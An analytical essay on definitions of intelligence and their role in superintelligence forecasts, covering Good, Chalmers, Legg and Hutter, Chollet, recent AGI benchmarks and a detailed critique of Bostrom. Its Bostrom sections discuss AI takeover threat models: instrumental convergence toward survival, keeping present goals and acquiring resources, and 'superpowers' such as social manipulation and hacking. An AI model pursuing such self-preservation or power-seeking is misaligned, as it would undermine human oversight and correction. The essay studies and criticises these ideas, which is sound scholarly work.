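# Definitions of intelligence and their role in superintelligence forecasts

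## What superintelligence forecasts claim and the ways intelligence is defined

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the idea is about as old as electronic computing. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that machines, once they could think, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

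Forecasts of superintelligence usually consist of a chain of claims. Machines first match humans across most cognitive tasks, a stage called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then surpass the most capable humans. Some of these machines work on AI itself, and because each improvement helps produce the next, capability rises far and fast. This feedback process is called the intelligence explosion. The resulting systems gain power and use it to pursue their own goals, which may differ from those their makers intended.

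A reader can accept the early claims and reject the later ones. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing Bostrom's book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, thinks the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals and not on how smart it is. On Koch's view, a narrow program that maximised investment returns regardless of the consequences could do terrible harm without being clever at anything else. But most forecasters rely on intelligence at nearly every step. They need some property that machines can have more of than people do, and having more of it must make a machine better at building machines and at getting its way. Loose vocabulary makes it hard to tell whether one property does all of this. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence"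 and the older "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

### Good's argument

The term "ultraintelligence" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who also supplied the argument for the middle of the chain. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

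Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the machine's ability to design better machines, not on the rest of his definition. The definition includes that ability because it covers *all* intellectual activities, and hardly anyone would deny that engineering is one. A machine that beats every human at physics, law and chess but designs computers no better than an average engineer is not ultraintelligent, and it would not start an explosion. One that beats everyone at designing AI might start an explosion even if it is hopeless at law and therefore fails to meet the definition.

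In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers first restates Good's argument using three levels of machine: one at least as intelligent as an average human, one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers concedes that these levels make sense only if there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared between systems. For readers who doubt this, he gives a second version that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It applies to any capacity G such that having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G; programming skill is a candidate. Chalmers argues that if people can build a machine with more G than they have, G will explode, absent a disaster or a decision to stop, and so will any other capacity that rises with it. Which capacities rise with G is an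 empirical question, and Chalmers finds it easier to believe that the capacity to do science would than that the capacity to be happy would.

Diminishing returns could undermine either version. Good assumed without argument that a better designer always makes a correspondingly better designer. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and describes how it might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might produce only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level, which would hardly be an explosion. No definition of intelligence can rule this out, because it depends on how hard machines are to improve.

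The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. None did, which is evidence against his timing more than against the idea that machines could design better machines.

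### Four kinds of definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Most of these, and most later definitions of AGI, measure intelligence by one of four things: scores on mental tests, success at achieving goals across environments, performance on a list of human tasks, or efficiency at learning new skills. Other writers classify definitions differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds five families of AGI definition and a sixth position, which is to leave the term undefined. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses a different set of four families and concludes that no definition in any of them is operationally satisfactory on its own.

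In 1923, the psychologist E. G. Boring defined intelligence purely by test scores: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." This definition is less empty than it sounds, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The general factor, or g, accounts statistically for these positive correlations. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant model of human abilities, g is at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it and dozens of narrow ones at the base.

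AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to this literature, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes. One exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both models are now old, but the unevenness of the results is still instructive. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would suggest amnesia in a person. The theory describes how abilities go together in people, and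 they may not go together in the same way in a machine.

Definitions based on success at goals do not refer to human beings. Legg and Hutter found three features common to the seventy definitions they collected: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, it relates to the agent's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when objectives and surroundings change. From these they derived their own definition, which they have also expressed as a formula: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals across many different environments. The definition does not mention learning or understanding because, they argue, an agent could not succeed in so many environments without them.

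Companies and forecasters mostly prefer definitions based on lists of human tasks. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no canonical set of tasks for comparing them with a machine. It concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This does not seem a good enough reason to abandon such definitions, since a forecaster can always specify the humans and the tasks, but different forecasters specify different ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists one standard that requires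 competence in most human professions at the level of a typical person and another that requires performance of virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of the best professionals. A machine could meet the lower standard well before the higher one.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks that all such lists measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system skill at any task, either by building in the relevant knowledge or by letting it practice without limit. People rightly take a strong human chess player to be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program may have become strong without any such ability, in which case its play shows the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring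 skills. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

To measure this, Chollet made a set of visual puzzles called ARC. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists believe humans know from birth: that the world contains objects, that some of these pursue goals, and a little about number and geometry. Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for every possible agent. He holds that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one researchers can study meaningfully for now. He offers his definition as a useful one for research, not as the only correct one.

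These definitions measure different quantities, and one system can rate high on one and low on another. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, against each family of definitions, the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outdoes a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under the definitions based on test scores and learning efficiency, and the result for economic substitution was inconclusive because there wasn't enough data on whether AI was replacing workers. The systems have since improved a great deal. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so someone else might get different details, but careless scoring would be unlikely to explain the disagreement between definitions.

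### What a forecaster needs from a definition

A definition of intelligence can serve a forecast in three ways. It can specify what event the forecaster is predicting. It can support the forecast's causal steps, if a machine that meets the definition would do what the forecaster predicts next. And it can let people check, at the time, whether the event has happened.

Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that OpenAI and Microsoft once needed a definition of AGI precise enough to determine legal rights under a contract. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, they agreed that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The clause has since lapsed. Accountants could have checked whether the definition was met, although lawyers could have disputed the words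 "able to generate". But the definition doesn't support Good's argument, which requires machines that can design better machines. A company could earn $100 billion by selling subscriptions to a system that had never improved a machine.

Good's definition has the opposite fault. It supports the next step in his argument by construction, but nobody could finish checking whether a machine meets it, because a tester would need a list of all intellectual activities and the cleverest person at each. The tests of Hendrycks and colleagues are much easier to apply, but they warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic spread. Sarma and colleagues list one definition that seems designed to support the causal argument, a system that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. This definition covers only the activity that Good's argument needs, and it leaves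 open whether such a system would be good at gaining power.

As of late 2026, AI systems outperform people on many of the tests that researchers devised to show what machines lack, but their abilities remain uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed a model from Anthropic in software engineering. Newer models have since passed those scores. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, tests systems on unfamiliar interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around it. The same model scored 99 percent with different software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached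 100 percent in December, again with a special set-up. Even when a test gives an exact score, people must therefore decide whether the software around a model counts as part of the system being tested.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called GPT-6 Astra AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of such claims, disputes this. He grants that the ARC results are impressive but denies that success on the test proves AGI, despite the test's name, and he expects the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. More testing will show how robust the model is, but it can't settle the part of the dispute that is about what the term "AGI" requires.

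## What Bostrom's account says and assumes about intelligence

Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, and the changes in wording affect what would count as one. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), a paper mainly about when superintelligence might arrive, gives the earliest definition. It describes an intellect that is "much smarter" than even the most gifted people at almost everything, and it explicitly counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) tentatively defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

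### The definitions of 1998 and 2014

Bostrom doesn't specify in the 2014 sentence which humans he has in mind. In the next chapter he makes the comparison with the best current human minds, though only across "many very general cognitive domains", and he admits that this is "still quite vague". A machine far beyond everybody at everything would meet every version of the definition, but one with uneven abilities might not. For example, a machine that outclasses the best scientists and engineers but handles people worse than an average adult does would fail the 1998 definition, which includes social skills. It might meet the looser 2014 wording, depending on how many domains count as "many".

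The 1998 definition included wisdom, and so did Bostrom's (2009) short essay *Superintelligence*, which described intelligence as the whole "panoply of cognitive capacities". In the later book of the same title, Bostrom no longer requires wisdom, which he takes to mean getting the important things approximately right. He imagines an organization that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects some catastrophic risk and collapses. He still counts it as a superintelligence if it is good enough at solving intellectual problems. This narrower usage suits his purpose better, since a capable machine could be dangerous whether or not it was wise.

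In both texts Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. In 1998 he allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In the book he adds that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions, but that he is concerned with the causes and consequences of superintelligence. Someone who thinks no machine will ever truly understand anything can therefore accept the forecast, provided they think a machine could perform well enough without understanding.

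In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies and the scientific community were superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. He didn't explain what makes something an intellect. Having only one part can't be the requirement, because the same passage allows a superintelligence to consist of networked computers. Poor performance at conversation is easier to check, but it would exclude a company only while the company remained bad at it. By 2014 Bostrom was describing firms, countries and even humankind as loosely defined systems that solve intellectual problems. He still thought none was superintelligent, but now because none performed well enough.

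### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain. An emulation running ten thousand times faster than the original brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the original speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In 1998, Bostrom had called this kind of mind a "weak superintelligence". Speed superintelligence is the easiest form to define, because the definition only requires measuring how long tasks take.

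It is less clear how useful this speed would be. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, cites the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thinking wouldn't speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Bostrom expects a fast mind to prefer working with digital objects for much the same reason. To a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

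A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organized so that the whole "vastly outstrips" any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing institution can qualify, because the standard of comparison is the best performance of the early twenty-first century. Bostrom notes that present-day humanity might come close to qualifying if the standard were the Pleistocene level instead. He illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's caliber is born once for every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and its civilization is a collective superintelligence even if its members are only loosely organized.

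The example assumes that more scientists produce proportionally more science. In the discussion under another of the reading group's guides, *Superintelligence 5*, one participant disputed this with figures from four lists of important advances. In these figures, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists, by a rough guess, rose by about the same factor. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The figures may also reflect how the lists were compiled more than how science progressed, since people who list great advances tend to pick a few from each period however much happened in it. But if the decline is even partly real, 700,000 Einsteins would achieve much less than 700,000 times what one did.

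Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This barely defines the term, and he concedes that the concept is murky and explains it by analogy. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large and well-ordered societies, but none of these animals does science. Something about the structure of the human brain must therefore account for much of the difference. Otherwise normal people with congenital amusia can't recognize a simple tune, which suggests that some talents need dedicated circuitry. There may be useful talents for which no human has the circuitry. Bostrom thinks that a new talent as valuable as language would make people superintelligent.

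Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could in time build the others, so they have what he calls the same indirect reach. This equivalence is weak because, as Bostrom notes, humans also have that indirect reach if they can eventually build a superintelligence. Direct reach, meaning what a system can do as it stands, is harder to compare, and he suspects that there may be no definite ordering. A fast mind is best at long chains of steps that must happen in sequence, and a large group is best at work that its members can divide. He thinks quality would count for most "in some vague sense", because some problems may defeat any number of ordinary minds. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hacks could write the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*.

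### Intelligence as skill in choosing means

Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" more narrowly when he discusses what a superintelligence would want, and some critics accuse him of switching meanings. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) takes it to be "something like instrumental rationality", meaning skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He repeats this almost word for word in the book. The definition applies whatever the ends are, so an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and does so very efficiently, is intelligent in this sense.

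This usage leads directly to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. His one-sentence argument for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, so skill at searching doesn't commit an agent to any particular goal.

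Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which could take some intelligence. An intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also points out that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goal would be equally easy to build, and he thinks a simple goal such as calculating digits of pi would be much easier to give a machine than anything resembling human values.

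An old philosophical reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis is that, if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover them and be moved to act well. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, so he offers three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. It might be highly intelligent without having the relevant beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

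Bostrom treats rationality separately from intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man needn't be unintelligent, because he could still be excellent at predicting, planning and getting what he wants. If full rationality requires something more, such as sensitivity to objective reasons, a superintelligence might lack it and still have an enormous effect on the world.

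The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) argues that these defenses are weak. It says that the suggestion about alien minds more or less restates the thesis, and calls the reply to Parfit "a dubious definitional game". Its better point is that a good planner needs accurate beliefs about the world. If there are facts about what is worth doing, it is odd to assume that a mind could be superb at discovering every other kind of fact but miss these. This is a problem for the claim that intelligence might not bring moral beliefs. It doesn't affect the claim that other desires might be stronger, though the post doubts that too, arguing that a moral belief would supply a decisive reason. Bostrom's view is more plausible here, because people often act against their moral beliefs.

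Bostrom also holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, so an agent's final goals may matter less than they seem to. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and the shared goals he lists are survival, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He qualifies the claim about cognition more carefully than his critics usually acknowledge. Thinking uses resources, and an agent with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain. The agent most likely to value greater intelligence very highly is one with ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

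### Six superpowers and an IQ of 6,455

Bostrom declines to put a number on how intelligent a superintelligence would be. He writes in the book that if somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because psychologists know what they correlate with. For example, people who score 130 are more likely than those who score 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs. Nobody has such data for a machine with a score in the thousands. It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that answer test questions superbly but have less general intelligence than a normal adult. A better test, designed for machines as well as people, would not help him much, because he would still need to know what a superhuman score meant for the machine's ability to get things done.

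Bostrom therefore lists six tasks that would matter to a machine trying to gain power, and says that a system which is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". The six are intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, itself included), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, also from the reading group, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A program that hacks better than any individual would fall well short if the world's security engineers, using their own software, could together keep it out.

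A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but a machine wouldn't need to start with all of them. A machine that was good enough at intelligence amplification could give itself the others, including the social skills people tend to imagine a computer would lack. Bostrom is unsure whether a machine could have one superpower and go without the rest for long. An AI that was superb at engineering might also need to understand what its users wanted and how its designs would behave outside the laboratory. But he thinks a very large collective of humanlike minds could conceivably be hugely productive and still lack the strategizing superpower. Such a group might meet his definition of a collective superintelligence without being the "full-blown" kind in his takeover scenario.

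Bostrom defines ability by success at these tasks. He describes strategizing, for example, partly as the ability to overcome intelligent opposition, so a machine with this superpower would be hard to stop by definition. The list describes what a dangerous machine could do, but it doesn't provide evidence that a machine very good at science or conversation could do these things.

### The rate equation

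To analyze how quickly a machine of roughly human ability might become a superintelligence, Bostrom proposes an equation. Let I be the system's intelligence and t be time. O is design effort, weighted by its quality, which he calls "optimization power". R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Then:

dI/dt = O / R

Intelligence rises quickly if people or machines put a lot of skilled effort into raising it (high O), or if it is easy to raise (low R). Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its three quantities. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, regrets that Bostrom supplies no units for them but finds the model useful for making intuitions explicit. Even with arbitrary units, the equation shows how much the forecast depends on assumptions about O and R.

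If a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and effort stays at 1 and recalcitrance at 10, its intelligence rises by 0.1 in each unit of time. This growth is linear, so the first doubling takes 10 units of time and the second takes 20.

Now suppose the system does all the work of improving itself and its effort equals its intelligence, so that O = I. With recalcitrance still constant at k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. Each doubling takes k ln 2, or about 6.9 units.

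If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I²/k. If k/I₀ = 10, where I₀ is the starting level of intelligence, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25. The total time approaches 10 as the doublings continue, so intelligence becomes infinite at t = k/I₀. A real machine would reach physical limits first.

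| Design effort | Recalcitrance | Growth | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | linear | 10 | 9,990 |
| I | 10 | exponential | 6.9 | 69 |
| I | 10/I | infinite at t = 10 | 5 | 9.99 |
| I | 10 × I | linear | 10 | 9,990 |

The last row is a simple form of a case that Benthall raises. If improvements get harder in proportion to the system's intelligence, the difficulty cancels out the feedback and there is no explosion. Bostrom says that people often make the easiest improvements first and that recalcitrance then rises, so Benthall is wrong to write that Bostrom doesn't mention that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence. But Bostrom doesn't work out an example in which it rises, and both of his worked examples are explosive.

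One of them is the exponential case above. In the other, Bostrom supposes that outside researchers apply a constant effort c and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvement in hardware and software. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. Eventually the system's own effort equals that of the outsiders. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, because the system drives most of its own improvement from then on. After the crossover, the equation is dI/dt = (c + I) × I. He reports that the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and that capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

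Solving the equation confirms the first and last of these figures, but the thousandfold point comes at about 17.97 months. At 17.9 months the system has grown only about 260-fold. The slip is harmless, but it shows how steep the curve is near the end, where growth goes from 260-fold to 1,000-fold in about two days.

The assumption of constant effort matters much more. Bostrom assumes that effort stayed the same while progress kept up its pace, and infers that improvement was getting easier. But in 1998 he noted that producing a new chip took about 400 engineers, that the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development, and that these figures had grown over the years. If effort grew in proportion to capability, the same history of steady doubling implies constant recalcitrance. The system's capability would then grow exponentially after the crossover, without becoming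 infinite. Bostrom offers both examples only as illustrations and says that many other trajectories are possible.

Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance near the human level. Enough computing power might already be for sale to run many copies of the new machine, or to run it much faster. The machine might also be able to learn a great deal quickly by reading. He imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and that masters the Library of Congress in a few weeks. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why such a system wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of internet text from the start, so a later machine of the same kind would have less to gain from reading.

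Benthall goes further and argues that recalcitrance would be high for prediction, which is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. He considers an ideal predictor that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' rule as data come in. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't intelligently choose better starting probabilities, because any good reason for changing them would itself be data. It could collect better data, but only by interacting with the outside world, which would limit its pace. Benthall concludes that a system won't get far by rewriting its own software. These limits are real, but he doesn't estimate how far below them present systems operate. Bostrom's machine can also buy hardware and gather information, so a limit on software alone wouldn't stop it from improving.

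A system might also remain far from the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company made web searches 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, and Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google's product speeds up the company's own work, but far too little to cause explosive growth. The feedback would be much stronger if an AI did most of the work of AI research. Bostrom concludes that a transition is more likely to last between minutes and a few years than decades, though he doesn't rule out the slower one.

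### What the account takes for granted

Bostrom spends few pages on what intelligence is, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats this as the biggest problem with his argument. His account depends on at least five assumptions about intelligence, some of which he defends.

1. Abilities are comparable across very different minds. Bostrom mostly takes this as given. He reproduces a line drawn by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which a mouse and a chimpanzee come well before a "village idiot" and Einstein, who are almost next to each other. He argues for putting the two humans close together, on the ground that human brains are nearly identical in structure. He doesn't argue that all minds belong on one line, and his own doubts about ranking the three forms of superintelligence are a reason to think that they might not.

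2. There is a lot of room above the human level. This is the assumption that Bostrom defends in most detail. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles. Signals travel along nerve fibers at up to 120 meters a second, against 300 million for light. A brain has to fit inside a skull and a computer can fill a warehouse. People can also copy software exactly, edit it and transfer what one copy has learned to the others. This makes a strong case for speed and for numbers. The case for quality is weaker, because it relies on an analogy with animals and on talents that nobody has yet observed.

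3. Improvement feeds on itself. Bostrom argues for half of this. He gives good reasons to expect that design effort would increase as machines became more capable, first because success would attract money and researchers and later because the machines would do the work. About recalcitrance he is much less certain, and he grants that its shape in the relevant region is "not yet well characterized". The explosion requires that recalcitrance not rise fast enough to cancel the growing effort, and for this he has only suggestive examples.

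4. Intelligence yields power. Bostrom argues for this from human history: a slightly expanded set of mental faculties put one species of ape in charge of the planet, so a much larger advantage should have even greater effects. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, answers that brains had already grown by a much larger amount before humans appeared, without any such result. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks why the right comparison isn't an elephant and a mouse. A participant in the reading group's discussion added that people 20,000 years ago had nearly the same intelligence as people today and very little of their power. What they lacked was accumulated knowledge. Bostrom agrees that accumulation did much of the work and expects a machine to accumulate knowledge faster, but this makes the step from intelligence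 to power less direct than the comparison with apes suggests.

5. Intelligence is separable from goals. Bostrom argues for this mainly by answering objections, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* points out. If intelligence means skill in choosing means, the assumption is nearly true by definition. If it includes the wisdom that he listed in 1998, the assumption needs an argument that he doesn't give, because a wise agent might be one that cares about the right things.

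## The case for defining intelligence by what a system can achieve

Forecasts of superintelligence are mostly about what machines will do, so their defenders often define intelligence by results. On this view, a system is intelligent to the extent that it succeeds at a wide range of things, by whatever means. Chalmers stipulates a purely behavioral measure of intelligence for his version of the argument, because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or really intelligent.

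Two well-known philosophical objections have little force against such a definition. Ned Block described a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every reply in a table. John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Both concluded that good performance isn't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reply that they don't care whether a machine succeeds by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. A measure of performance will register understanding wherever it improves performance, and if it never does, its absence makes no practical difference. For a forecaster this is the right answer, because a machine that could win a war would be dangerous however it worked.

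Deciding how to combine results from different tasks is harder. A definition based on results has to do this, because a machine might be excellent at chess but very bad at selling insurance.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula is the most ambitious attempt to define intelligence by what a system can achieve. They start with an agent and an environment that take turns: the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The rewards determine the agent's goal. In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If they are biased, another guess may do better, and an intelligent agent would notice this and switch. Almost any game,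 test or practical problem fits this format.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is its expected reward summed over every environment that a computer could simulate, with each environment weighted by its simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

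The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of intelligence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

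They also want to reward good judgment more than luck. In another of their examples, a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after every "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" each time. The player doesn't know that the thirteenth "Yes" will get him shot, and only someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive. The formula averages over so many environments that such accidents should matter little.

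The definition ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in almost all others. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher, and one that also remembers its previous move and plans two steps ahead scores higher still. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, though no real computer could run it.

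Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much better than some machine learning algorithms. This matters for forecasting because "far above human level" doesn't specify a point on the scale unless the human level is known.

### How far the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A is excellent in the simplest one and poor in the others. Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and very good in the others.

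| Environment | Weight | Reversed weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total with original weights** | | | **0.575** | **0.5375** |
| **Total with reversed weights** | | | **0.275** | **0.725** |

With the original weights, A is slightly more intelligent than B. With the weights reversed, B is far ahead, although neither agent has changed. A much smaller change would also put B ahead. If the shortest program for the first environment were one bit longer, that environment's weight would fall to 1/4, and A would score 0.325 to B's 0.4375.

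As Legg and Hutter acknowledge, a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the reference machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor, but that can be enough to reorder agents, as in the toy case. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple.

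Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the problem can get with an environment in which one first action earns the maximum reward forever and the other earns nothing forever. The theory permits giving this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. More generally, for any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some permissible weighting gives that policy a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Other weights can give AIXI a score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure of intelligence, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

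Prediction doesn't have the same problem. For an ideal predictor of computable sequences, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice matters only for short sequences, because a long enough record of observations outweighs it. The difference is that a predictor finds out what happened next whatever it guessed, whereas an agent that wrongly believes an action leads to disaster never tries it and so never discovers its mistake.

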